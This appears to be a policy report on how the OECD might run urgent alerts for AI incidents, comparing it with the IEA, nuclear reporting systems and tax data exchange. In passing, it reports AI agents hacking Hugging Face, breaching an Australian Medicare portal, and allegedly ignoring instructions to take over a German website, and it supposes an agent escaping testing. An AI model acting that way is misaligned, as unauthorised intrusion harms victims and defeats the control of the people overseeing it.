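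*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Several outlets have called this an investigation, but formal proceedings have not yet opened. They could open in December or slip to January, five months or more after the hack, and could end in a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales.

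In the autumn, the Commission was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It was far from being able to warn anyone, because a duty officer would need to know within the hour where the EU was affected.

There is no public sign that the AI Office sent other governments, inside or outside the EU, an urgent warning about the Hugging Face hack. On 18 November, four months after the hack, the AI Board, where the member states sit, heard a general briefing on technological developments. The Act's Advisory Forum had received a similar briefing two days earlier, which covered incidents, AI capabilities and the automation of AI research.

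The Office may have made some calls in private. OpenAI had announced the hack itself, so other governments would have learned nothing new from a message that only reported it. They could have used the details that companies tend to give regulators but leave out of press statements, such as which other systems the agents had tried and what traces to look for.

Reporting was also patchy. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about an episode in May, when thousands of the company's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission told Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew what had happened and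 was in touch with the company. A channel that relied on formal reports to the Office would have carried two of these three incidents, all of which involved OpenAI.

The Office also has a tool for whistleblowers. In a case like Medicare, one could matter more than a better reporting form, because for four weeks only people at OpenAI could have warned Australia.

### Where a shared report could have helped

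The Hugging Face hack is also the best argument for the OECD's format. The hack prompted OpenAI to search its old runs for similar behaviour, and that search uncovered the Medicare breach. Other developers could have run the same search on their own agents, and a good incident report, shared across the industry in July, would have given them a reason to look and some idea of what to look for.

This is the only way the OECD's work might have shortened the 54 days, for Australia or, failing that, for the next victim. If OpenAI had noticed the German episode promptly in May and followed it up with the same kind of search, it might even have tightened its controls before the Medicare breach in June. That is speculative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two incidents had a common cause.

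A report that reaches the right engineers within a week or two would be enough for this, without a duty officer. A common format makes reports from several companies easier to compare, but someone has to collect them and pass them on. OpenAI published a technical report on the hack and allowed a third-party investigation, so other developers could learn from this incident without the OECD's help, but they can't be sure the next company will be as open.

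### What Australia reviewed

On the day Prime Minister Albanese made the breach public, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a "rapid review" of how the government handles cyber incidents that involve AI. The review's *Terms of Reference* covers escalation routes between agencies, what AI companies should have to tell the government, and whether the criminal law is adequate. It also mentions Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", which suggests that the government saw the breach as more than a domestic failure.

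The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. Besides the reporting duty, they include options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place".

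Perhaps it did, but the documents tabled two weeks later showed that a warning took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office. Those documents came out only because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. Other governments probably also have inboxes that nobody monitors, and they would learn more from an honest account of how this one failed than from the list of recommendations. Australia could share the full report with them confidentially if there were an agreed way to do it.

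### Would a worse emergency have gone the same way?

The Medicare breach did little damage. Albanese called its direct implications "minor", and Marles said the data was "not particularly sensitive" and that the government had since published it. Officials who see such a breach only as a flaw in a statistics website have no reason to call the prime minister about it on a Friday night.

A fast-spreading emergency would probably be noticed sooner. If an agent had shut down Medicare payments, pharmacists would have complained within hours, avoiding most of the 54-day delay. OpenAI would also have found it harder to wait for a complete account. The delays in this case are therefore a better guide to quiet intrusions, in which an agent takes something or leaves something behind and nobody complains, than to disasters that people can see.

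The 36 hours in the inbox were about 1.5% of the 97-day Medicare timeline and made almost no difference in that case. But an attack that spreads overnight could be over in less than 36 hours, so a contact point could be far more useful in the kind of event that governments would build an alert system for.

The same change of setting would help the OECD's tools less. Pharmacists' complaints would reach the newspapers within hours, giving the monitor reports to find, but its software would still wait a day or more before creating a record. An engineer could fill in the OECD's form that afternoon but would have nowhere to send it for urgent attention. Australia and the United States have both been OECD members since 1971, but membership gave neither OpenAI nor Services Australia a contact to call.

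## Which countries are in, which are out, and how much does it matter?

OpenAI's agent happened to get into a portal in a country that belongs to every group behind the OECD's incident tools. If the portal had been in Kenya or Vietnam, OpenAI could still have emailed its owner, but an OECD alert channel would have had nobody in either government to warn, because neither country belongs to the OECD or GPAI.

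### Three lists of countries

The OECD has 38 members, including the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Türkiye, four Latin American countries and most of Europe. The OECD's *Participation Plan* for its statistics committee lists eight more countries as candidates to join: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand.

Joining the OECD takes years, and the obstacles can be unrelated to AI. The OECD opened talks with Croatia in January 2022, and *Ulazak u OECD zaokružit će hrvatske strateške interese* (Jerković, 2026) still described Croatia's entry as a future event in October 2026. That month, Romania's prime minister-designate said his country was ready "technically speaking", apart from "one small detail" (AGERPRES, *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD*, 2026), but it was still outside in early November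 (ACTMedia, *PM Niculescu : Romania remains fully committed to joining OECD*, 2026). Trade unions want Thailand to close a gap in labour rights before it joins (TUAC, *OECD engagement and accession*). Governments that wanted Thailand in an AI alert system would probably need to include it before its labour law changed.

GPAI is somewhat wider, with all 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The OECD says Malta and Saudi Arabia also joined in February 2026. The EU takes part, but four of its countries (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania) are not members in their own right, so a GPAI alert would reach EU institutions but not necessarily those four governments.

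The third list covers non-members that have adhered to the OECD AI Principles. In December 2023 there were eight, according to the OECD (2024): Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia followed in 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the total at ten. Adhering means promising to promote and implement the principles, which are not legally binding. Adhering does not bring a seat in GPAI, and Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine don't have one.

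### What each kind of seat allows

Non-members can take part in OECD committees. The OECD has three grades of partner, and its *Participation Plan* for the Digital Policy Committee and the working party on AI sets out what accession candidates may do. GPAI has its own terms, which it agreed when it partnered with the OECD (GPAI, 2024).

| Status | What the country can attend | Does it share in decisions? |
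|---|---|---|
| OECD member | Everything | Yes |
| Associate | Everything in one committee or project, except talks on new OECD members | Yes |
| Accession candidate | All discussions except confidential sessions, with the related documents | No |
| Participant | All of a committee's non-confidential meetings | No |
| Invitee | One meeting at a time, non-confidential items only | No |
| GPAI member | All GPAI meetings | Yes, within GPAI |
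| GPAI observer | Plenary discussions | No |

These rules cover meetings and documents. The OECD would have to write new ones for alerts, but the existing rules are its starting point. A warning about an unpatched weakness would almost certainly be confidential, and only members and Associates have a right to confidential material. If the OECD ran an alert channel as it runs a committee, Indonesia and Thailand could discuss how the channel worked but would not receive its most important warnings.

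Brazil's position would depend on which body ran the alert system. As an accession candidate, it does not take part in OECD committee decisions, but in GPAI it has the same rights as Germany.

### China's own organisation

China is on none of the three lists, although it works with the OECD on other subjects as a "Key Partner". In June 2019 the G20's leaders, including those of China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's, according to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Beijing therefore doesn't seem to object to the wording of the principles.

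China wants a different forum. Its 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, as Basu notes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026). China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). By mid-August there were 38.

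No OECD member was among the first 37, but three GPAI members were. The table uses that list.

| Country | OECD | GPAI | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Member | No |
| India | No | Member | No |
| Singapore | No | Member | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Member | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No |
| Oman | No | No | Founder |
| Brazil | Accession candidate | Member | Founder |
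| Serbia, Senegal | No | Members | Founders |
| Indonesia | Accession candidate | No | Founder |
| Russia | No | No | Founder |
| China | No | No | Founder and host |

The OECD ended Russia's accession process in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and suspended the country from its bodies the following month.

WAICO's priorities are training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work, so it is not a rival alert system. But it competes with the OECD for governments' loyalty, and China stresses that any state can join. Quartz (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a cooperation body open to every nation in June 2026, while the G7 was meeting in France without China. A Chinese research institute contrasts WAICO with American-led "exclusive small-multilateral mechanisms", according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation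 established in Shanghai*. Officials in Beijing would probably put an OECD alert channel in that category.

They would also have to reconcile it with their doctrine of "digital sovereignty", under which each state chooses its own path in AI and others respect the choice. A foreign duty officer asking what happened inside a Chinese laboratory would test that doctrine. Still, China already accepts a similar duty in public health. The International Health Regulations oblige it to answer the WHO's questions, and it did so about Wuhan, though slowly. So Beijing can accept such a duty when it comes from a UN treaty that it helped to negotiate.

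### Is the United States still committed?

The United States belongs to the OECD and GPAI, and the OECD's *How to apply effective governance to harness the benefits of A.I* still lists it among their members. But Basu writes that the Trump administration began 2026 by pulling out of several other bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build up their cybersecurity. The administration has also cut the State Department's budget and staff for cyber diplomacy.

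American officials helped to write the OECD's reporting format, but they did so in 2024, under the previous administration.

The current US administration seems to prefer groups that it leads. The main example is Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains that started in December 2025 with seven countries and now has 25 signatories. In summer 2026, the State Department also drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries against "duplicative initiatives" in AI. According to TNW's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, the draft did not mention China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August.

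The US government could see an OECD alert channel as one more duplicate, or as an easy way to give partners a reason to stay close to the United States. Which view it takes matters a great deal, because most of the companies with something to report are American.

### Where the models are, and where the harm could land

NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes computing power, data and talent as heavily concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and France's Mistral is in Paris. An OECD channel would therefore cover the home governments of nearly all the leading developers outside China.

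The big gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cited by TNW. Developers have built more than 300,000 other models from Qwen.

China's absence matters less for Chinese models that anyone can download. If a German firm runs a Qwen-based agent on its own servers and the agent goes wrong, the logs are in Germany. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, may not know about the failure, and it can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. German officials could warn the other members without Beijing's help, and researchers anywhere could download the same model and try to reproduce the fault.

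China's absence matters much more for events inside Chinese companies. The Medicare breach went unreported for months because only OpenAI could have known about it. The same would be true if an agent escaped during testing at a company in Hangzhou and got into a hospital in Singapore. No government in the channel would have authority over the company. Singapore could tell the others what it had found in its own network, but not which other systems the agent had tried.

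Many countries that mostly use AI made elsewhere belong to neither GPAI nor WAICO. GPAI's 46 members and WAICO's first 37 make 80 countries, because three belong to both. That leaves 113 of the UN's 193 members outside both groups. A hospital in Ghana or Bangladesh, which are both among the 113, may well run the same American software as one in Sweden.

### The case for a small club

Supporters of a limited membership can start with the best-documented agent incidents of 2026, which hit organisations in Australia, Germany and the United States. All three are OECD members, and so is the home country of the developers involved. A channel that worked only among the OECD's members would have been able to carry warnings about every one of them. (This evidence is a little circular, since countries with a free press and laws on disclosure are also the ones where such incidents come to light.)

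Several members also have or plan laws that require companies to report incidents. Expanding the channel to more countries would add few governments that can compel developers to report, unless China joined.

The strongest argument for keeping the group small is probably trust, because each additional recipient of a confidential warning could leak it. Suppose each government has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking a given warning, independently of the others. With 38 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32%. With 46 it is 37%, and with all 193 UN members it is 86%. A company that expects a leak will wait until it has a fix before sending the warning, so governments won't receive it early.

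But GPAI's members are less like-minded than its membership criteria suggest. Applicants are asked to adhere to principles that include respect for "human rights and democratic values", and to show that they play a proactive role in responsible AI grounded in human rights. GPAI then admitted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. GPAI members Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to WAICO, as does China. GPAI's terms rule out any distinction between members, so a US warning would go to Serbia on the same terms as to the UK. Members could agree on different working methods for alerts, but only by consensus.

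Restricting the channel to the OECD's 38 members would avoid some of this, but it would also exclude India, which has an enormous number of AI users, and Singapore. Leaving out Singapore would be strange, because it is one of the few governments that have asked for something like this channel, and it has done more than most to promote sharing incident reports across borders. Its minister for digital development co-chaired the meeting of GPAI ministers in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026).

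### What a small club costs

An OECD channel without China would not cover incidents between the United States and China, where a quick message might do the most good. Suppose an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese government network during a test, without being told to. Australia could treat the Medicare breach as an embarrassing accident because it is an American ally and OpenAI eventually explained what had happened. Chinese officials who found American software in their systems would have good reason to suspect espionage. A prompt call from Washington might calm them, but it could not go through the OECD channel. In July 2026, the two governments were preparing their first official talks on AI under Trump, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A direct line between them would do more for this problem than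 any change to the OECD's membership.

Leaving out most of the world creates a different risk. An AI agent that spreads through networks doesn't stop at the OECD's borders, and if nobody warns the countries outside, it can survive there and spread back to members. Those countries may also see an incident first. A bank in Nairobi might notice a faulty update hours before one in Copenhagen, but its government would have no way to alert members through the system.

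People also argue that governments elsewhere will distrust anything the OECD runs because they see it as a Western body. The evidence for this is mixed. The OECD has long been known as a "rich countries' club", a phrase used in the headline of CNA's *Southeast Asia's OECD hopefuls* (2026), but Thailand and Indonesia are both trying to join, partly to raise their credibility and attract investment. Indonesia is also a founder of WAICO. Basu thinks developing countries want to deal with several powers at once and dislike having to choose. He also said in May 2026 that they had not backed China's proposed institutions. The signings in July made that partly out of date, but Indonesia's behaviour fits the rest of his account. These governments would probably welcome a warning about a hospital system from anyone, but it would be harder to ask them to report their own failures to the OECD.

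### News from everywhere, governments from some places

AIM covers non-members, as its records about Brazil's election and Russian data centres show, which can make the OECD's incident work look more global than it is. Russia's government had no part in the record about its data centres, and the OECD could not have checked it with Moscow. Where the state controls the press, AIM captures mainly what the state allows newspapers to print.

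Governments outside the OECD had more of a say in the reporting format. Perset and colleagues thank contributors from India, Brazil and Singapore, all of which were in GPAI when it approved the text, but they name nobody from a Chinese institution. A Chinese regulator could still use the format, which would make any later exchange of reports easier.

### Three ways to reach further

One option is to let non-members join the alert channel without joining anything else. The OECD already lets non-members join individual committees and projects in other fields. In December 2025 Romania became the first Associate of its committee on development aid, with the same rights as a member, including a say in decisions, except on the admission of OECD members to the committee (OECD, 2025). For a project on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the OECD asks non-members to show that they are willing to share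 information, and charges those in the G20 €50,000 and others €10,000. A similar information-sharing condition would make sense for an alert channel, since a country that wanted warnings would also have to send them.

Offering Associate or Participant status could fairly easily bring in countries like Kenya or the United Arab Emirates, but it is unlikely to bring in China. As an Associate, China would be entitled to everything in the project, including confidential material, and it is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to that. As a Participant, China would receive only non-confidential material, and it would have little reason to accept a lesser status in an organisation it doesn't belong to.

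Full GPAI membership is the more established route, but it is slow because every existing member has to agree to each newcomer. The partnership added two countries in its first 19 months with the OECD, while WAICO added nine in a month. The annual fee of €20,000 is low, but applicants must also be able to nominate AI experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, and a small ministry may find that harder. The countries with the fewest experts are also the ones that most need warnings from others.

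Members could instead publish warnings for everyone, which requires no negotiation and would be enough for some emergencies. In the invented TapWarden case, the most important message was how to disconnect the agent safely. A waterworks in any country could act on that message, and an attacker would gain little from reading it.

A public warning works badly when the details would help attackers. Members would then get the full message on Friday, and everybody else would get a cautious version after the supplier released its update, perhaps the following week. Public warnings also go only one way, so the bank in Nairobi could read them but couldn't report what it had seen unless the channel had an address for outsiders and someone on duty to read their messages. Australia's experience with a public inbox suggests that keeping someone on duty is the difficult part.

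The third possibility is a formal link to a wider body. GPAI and WAICO's council can both admit other intergovernmental organisations and outside countries as observers, so in principle each could sit in on the other's meetings. An observer in GPAI's Plenary would hear about general policy twice a year, which wouldn't help in an emergency, but the two secretariats could at least exchange telephone numbers and agree on a short list of events that warrant a call. Even this would need every GPAI member's consent, and the American government, which tells its partners to avoid "duplicative initiatives", might refuse.

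The UN would be a less awkward partner, because all these countries already belong to it. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs and China promoted its cheap open models as a public good. So far the dialogue is a forum for speeches and has nobody to receive an urgent warning from the OECD.

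## Can an organisation built for analysis run an urgent service?

The OECD also currently has no staff to issue urgent warnings. The OECD's *Organisational structure* describes a Secretariat of more than 3,500 people, including economists, lawyers, scientists and statisticians, who supply evidence for policymaking. They write reports that governments read when they have time. But the OECD and its attached agencies also run a few services that governments use in a hurry or trust with secrets. The record of those services can test the objection that nobody at the OECD does the kind of work an alert desk requires.

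### How the OECD decides

Officials from national governments do most of the OECD's business in more than 300 committees, working parties and other groups. Typically the Secretariat drafts a paper, delegates comment on it, and the draft is revised and recirculated until nobody objects. Committees also carry out peer reviews, in which officials from several countries examine another country's policies, question those responsible and publish advice. The country can ignore the advice, so a review has an effect mainly when the government finds it useful or is embarrassed by it. All the members reaffirmed their attachment to committees and peer review in 2006, as they prepared to enlarge the organisation, according to the OECD's *Résolutions du Conseil sur la gouvernance de l'Organisation* (2015), a collection of its governance rules.

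The OECD's founding Convention lets the Council adopt Decisions and Recommendations. A Decision legally binds every member that doesn't abstain. A Recommendation is not binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to carry it out. These descriptions come from the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Model Tax Convention* (2022), which also give a total of around 460 OECD legal instruments of all kinds since 1961.

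The common reporting framework ranks below the OECD AI Principles, which are a Recommendation. It is a paper that GPAI approved for release, and no government has promised to use it.

Decisions and Recommendations both need the agreement of all members, unless the members unanimously choose another method for a special case. Each member has one vote, and a single objection stops a proposal. If a member abstains, the proposal can still go ahead and apply to the others, so a government with doubts about an alert system could stay out without preventing the others from building one.

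The OECD Council normally meets once a month at ambassador level, and its members should receive documents in English and French at least seven days beforehand. Between meetings it can use a written procedure, which passes a proposal unless a delegation interrupts within seven days. If one does, the Council resumes its discussion where it left off. The governance rules give urgency as a reason for using this procedure, so a week is fast by the Council's standards. If the Finnish engineer in the invented TapWarden case had needed the Council's approval to warn Sweden on Friday night, approval would have come the following Friday at the earliest.

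But the Council would not have to approve each alert. The members could agree once on who may send alerts and in what circumstances, and leave the rest to a duty officer. The need for consensus would then delay the creation of the service but not its alerts. It is harder to say whether governments would delegate that much. The reporting format is not evidence either way, because the OECD produced it through its usual process.

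### A year for a form

Perset and colleagues spent about a year on the reporting format, a voluntary form with seven required fields. The expert group on AI incidents discussed drafts in February, April, June and October 2024. AIGO, the working party of government delegates, discussed the format in June, and GPAI's Plenary did so in November. GPAI's member governments approved the text by written procedure on 13 December, and the OECD published it at least seven weeks later, in February 2025.

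This is a reasonable pace for a standard. Perset and colleagues thank more than 40 delegates and outside experts, including people from IBM, Microsoft and several universities, and their comments take time to absorb. Governments are also less likely to quarrel later over wording they have already debated. But corrections could take just as long. If the first real emergency showed that the form needed a box for "still happening", adding one through the same process might take most of another year.

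### Who is on duty at the monitor?

The monitor is faster because it is automated, but the OECD runs it more like a research project than a public service. The OECD's expert group is developing it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds public-interest AI projects. The monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial supplier, and the language models named on the OECD's methodology page all come from OpenAI.

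An alert service built on the monitor would depend on a charity, a news company and OpenAI, a developer it might have to warn about. The OECD already uses OpenAI's models to help determine whether a story about OpenAI's agents counts as an incident. There is no sign that this has skewed the records, and the OECD could switch to another company's models. Governments would probably still want to discuss this arrangement before relying on the results in an emergency.

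The methodology page gives no staff count or emergency telephone number, and it mentions nobody who works nights or weekends. Someone might still answer an urgent call, but governments can't plan around a duty officer whom the OECD has never announced.

Staffing a desk around the clock would not be especially hard for the OECD, which has more than 3,500 staff. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,600 of them, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes five or six employees.

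Paying them reliably is more complicated. The OECD is funded mainly by its members, through assessed and voluntary contributions, and plans its work and budget in two-year programmes. All members pay for the core budget, known as Part I. The current programme covers 2025 and 2026, so an alert desk would need an amendment to that programme, a place in the next one, or money from a smaller group of governments. A foundation grant could pay for a trial, but it can end when the foundation's priorities change.

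### The agency that can decide in a day

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is the main reason to think the OECD could do urgent work despite its habits. In October 1973 Arab oil producers began cutting off supplies to several Western countries. On 15 November 1974 the OECD's Council responded by creating the IEA through a binding act, the *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency of the Organisation*. The Decision describes the agency as "an autonomous body within the framework of the Organisation".

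Sixteen of the OECD's 24 members joined the IEA at the start. Finland, France and Greece abstained. The Press' *New oil agency created* (1974), a New Zealand newspaper report, attributed the French boycott to a policy of avoiding any group that oil producers might find provocative. France could have blocked the Decision but let the others go ahead. All three abstainers have since joined, and in March 2026 they together pledged about 18 million barrels of oil to an IEA emergency release.

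The OECD Council gave the International Energy Agency a Governing Board made up of the participating countries. The board can make decisions that bind those countries, sets its own voting rules, and appoints the Executive Director with the OECD Secretary-General's agreement. It also sets each country's share of the agency's costs, which fall under a separate part of the OECD's budget. The agency's staff belong to the OECD Secretariat but answer to the agency. The people who handle oil emergencies and the people who write papers about AI incidents therefore have the same employer, but their bosses are different and have different powers.

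IEA countries that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. When something disrupts supply, IEA staff estimate the loss and consult producers and an industry advisory board. The Executive Director then consults the Governing Board on whether to release stocks. According to a pamphlet on the system (IEA, 2013), that consultation can be done in 24 hours if necessary. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* gives a longer estimate of "a couple of days".

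An oil crisis in 2026 tested the IEA's ability to respond urgently. War in the Middle East began on 28 February and cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. The Executive Director called an extraordinary meeting of member governments on 10 March, and the next day all 32 agreed to release 400 million barrels, according to the agency's announcement (IEA, 2026). It was the sixth and largest release in the agency's history. The countries' detailed contributions came to 426 million barrels, about 40% of them from the United States, according to a later breakdown (IEA, 2026). Members in Asia and Oceania planned to supply oil immediately, while those in the Americas and Europe would start at the end of March, according to an update (IEA, 2026).

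That is impressive for 32 governments that were giving up something valuable. But the IEA didn't have to warn anybody, because the war was already front-page news, and the decision came 11 days after the fighting started. The case shows that an agency inside the OECD can get governments to act together within about a day of a meeting. It is weaker evidence that one could reach a duty officer in Stockholm before midnight. But sending a warning costs far less than releasing oil, so governments might be willing to authorise warnings in advance instead of meeting each time.

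### What the IEA prepared beforehand

The release was quick partly because the members already had the oil, a formula for sharing the burden and a board that could commit them. They also practise in emergency exercises, which the IEA has run since 2002. In the first part, officials in the capitals work entirely by email to test whether they can communicate and collect data in an emergency. In the second, delegates go to Paris and work through invented disruptions. Services Australia might have learned from such an email exercise that nobody was watching its security inbox overnight.

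Every five years, other members assess how a country holds its emergency stocks. Peer review could also show whether each government's AI contact point responds when called.

The IEA also had to correct the trigger for its emergency measures, which its founding treaty had set high, at a 7% shortfall in oil supplies. In July 1984, almost ten years later, its Governing Board added a more flexible procedure for smaller disruptions because it recognised the value of responding rapidly, according to an IEA factsheet. Governments that wrote "serious AI incident" into an alert agreement would probably also find their first threshold wrong, and would need a way to change it without starting again, as the IEA's board could.

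The IEA has a partial answer to the problem of China. It has set up hotlines for supply emergencies with its Association countries, a group of non-member partners that includes China, and in 2015 it held a joint emergency exercise with China in Ningbo. An agency in the OECD family can evidently prepare for emergencies with China without making it a member. But oil is an easier subject, because China imports a great deal of it and wants steady supplies as much as Germany does, whereas a Chinese laboratory whose AI agent has escaped may see little advantage in telling foreigners.

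### Why nuclear alerts went elsewhere

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is older than the OECD. The OECD's predecessor adopted the NEA's statute as a Decision on 20 December 1957, and the OECD's Council approved it in 1961 (Nuclear Energy Agency, 1995, foreword). The agency has its own Steering Committee, which reports directly to the Council (Nuclear Energy Agency, *History of the NEA*). With the IAEA, the global nuclear body in Vienna, it developed two systems for sharing information about nuclear events. Each resembles something the OECD has built or might build for AI.

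The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale dates from 1990. It rates the seriousness of events from 0 to 7 so that officials everywhere can explain it to the public in the same terms. More than 70 countries use the scale. Governments rate their own events and share the ratings of the more serious ones, ideally within a day.

The scale, like the OECD's ladder from hazard to disaster, grades severity and is a poor guide to urgency. Japanese officials first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4. They raised it to 5 after a week and to 7, the level of Chernobyl, after a month. Anyone who waited for the final rating before acting would have missed the emergency. The early ratings were reasonable given the information available, and officials dealing with an escaped AI agent would also have to judge severity from incomplete information.

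The other is the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The NEA started it around 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and the IAEA joined a few years later. National coordinators report what went wrong at nuclear power plants and what others can learn from it, usually weeks or months later. Access is limited to regulators, plant operators and other nuclear professionals in the participating countries, which makes it easier to be frank about mistakes.

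This reporting system may be the more useful of the two models for AI. A similar restricted exchange for safety staff could have given other developers a detailed account of the Hugging Face hack within weeks, without anyone on call.

Neither system is the channel for nuclear alerts. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents and put the IAEA in charge of passing on the messages. The NEA had a legal mandate, its own committee and nearly thirty years' experience, but the Soviet Union belonged only to the IAEA. That was presumably a large part of why governments chose the IAEA, since the system needed to include the country that had just had the accident.

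In an earlier case, the OECD's *Decision of the Council* on dumping radioactive waste at sea gave the NEA a role in consultation and surveillance, but took account of the responsibilities that a global treaty had given the IAEA.

### Secrets that move once a year

Tax authorities trust the OECD family with much more sensitive information than AI companies have yet given it. Since 2017 they have used the Common Transmission System to send one another data about residents' foreign bank accounts. More than 100 jurisdictions exchange details of more than 100 million accounts a year. The OECD arranged for the system to be built, but its staff can't read the files, because the sender encrypts each one so that only the receiving authority can open it.

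The legal basis for exchanging tax information took decades to assemble. It includes the OECD's model tax convention, which is not binding because it is attached to a Recommendation. The Recommendation asks governments to follow the model when they write tax treaties with each other, and those treaties are binding. A separate multilateral convention lets countries exchange data without negotiating a treaty for every pair. Changing the model can also be slow. In 2002 the OECD's tax committee began a comprehensive review of the model's article on exchanging information, and changes followed in 2005, according to the OECD's commentary.

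Countries also check one another before they hand over the data. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which has more than 170 members and a secretariat at the OECD, assesses whether a tax authority can keep the information safe. An authority that fails may have to improve its security before it receives any data.

This is good evidence that an OECD-linked system can handle confidential material from countries with very different politics. An alert channel could reuse the encryption and security checks, but not the timetable. Most of the bank data is exchanged only once a year, up to nine months after the year it describes, and doesn't require overnight decisions.

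### A public notice board

The OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls needed much less preparation. It gathers notices from government authorities in 47 jurisdictions, which is more than the number of OECD members. Anyone can search the notices, so if one country has recalled a pushchair because its wheels come off, a parent or shop in another country can find out.

The OECD's Working Party on Consumer Product Safety developed the portal within the ordinary committee structure. The OECD doesn't have to protect secrets, because the information is already public when it arrives, or decide whether a danger is real, because the national authority has already done so. Perset and colleagues expect AI monitoring to serve similar goals, such as spotting safety problems early and dealing with them consistently.

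The portal has one important advantage over AIM, which is that its notices come from authorities rather than newspapers. A similar page for AI products would be useful once a regulator had ordered a company to withdraw one. In the TapWarden case, the page might have carried a notice the following week.

| Service | Legal basis | Who takes part | Speed | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
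| Oil stock releases | Binding Council Decision and a treaty | 32 countries | Decision in a day or two | Everyone, once governments agree |
| Nuclear event scale | Voluntary, under the NEA and IAEA | More than 70 countries | Ideally within a day, with later revisions | Everyone |
| Nuclear operating experience | Voluntary, under the NEA and IAEA | Mostly countries with nuclear power | Weeks to months | Nuclear professionals |
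| Tax data exchange | Treaties between governments | More than 100 jurisdictions | Mostly once a year | The receiving tax authority |
| Product recalls | Work of an OECD working party | 47 jurisdictions | After a national authority acts | Everyone |

### Does urgent work need its own board?

Not all operational work at the OECD needs a separate mandate, budget and governing board. A working party was enough for the recall portal, because the portal only collects public notices. Tax exchange is a mixed case, because the Global Forum has its own members and plenary, but the authority to send the data comes from treaties between governments, not from a Decision that set up a new agency.

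Only the oil stock releases require governments to decide something together at short notice, and the IEA has the strongest powers of any body considered here. It has a binding mandate, a board that can commit its members, its own part of the budget and an Executive Director who can call everyone to a meeting. This fits the view that urgent work needs separate authority, but it is only one case. Fear of another oil embargo may have led governments both to create a strong institution and to be willing to use it. If so, a similar institution would achieve less where governments had no such fear.

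The NEA's experience also suggests that a separate board is not enough. The NEA had one in 1986, and governments still made the IAEA responsible for alerts.

The OECD could build an alert system's governing body on GPAI, which already has a Council, a Plenary and an annual fee. But unlike the IEA, GPAI has no board that can bind its members, and the members have not authorised any official to send a warning in their name between the Plenary's twice-yearly meetings.

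Smaller groups of countries can sometimes act first. The 1974 Decision lets any two or more IEA countries carry out special activities within the agency's programme, and countries that stay out are not bound. The NEA's statute, OECD (1957), similarly provides for joint undertakings among countries that want them, but asks the agency to seek as many participants as possible. The AI programme would need similar rules if a few governments wanted to exchange alerts before the others were ready.

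The main obstacle is probably weak political pressure rather than slow procedures. The Council created the IEA about 13 months after the oil embargo began, roughly as long as the expert group and GPAI later spent on the AI incident form. But governments in 1974 had seen queues at their petrol stations, while the agent incidents of 2026 have so far led mostly to investigations, national reporting laws and a proposal for a voluntary pilot.

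## Should governments build alerts on the OECD's work, and what would it take?

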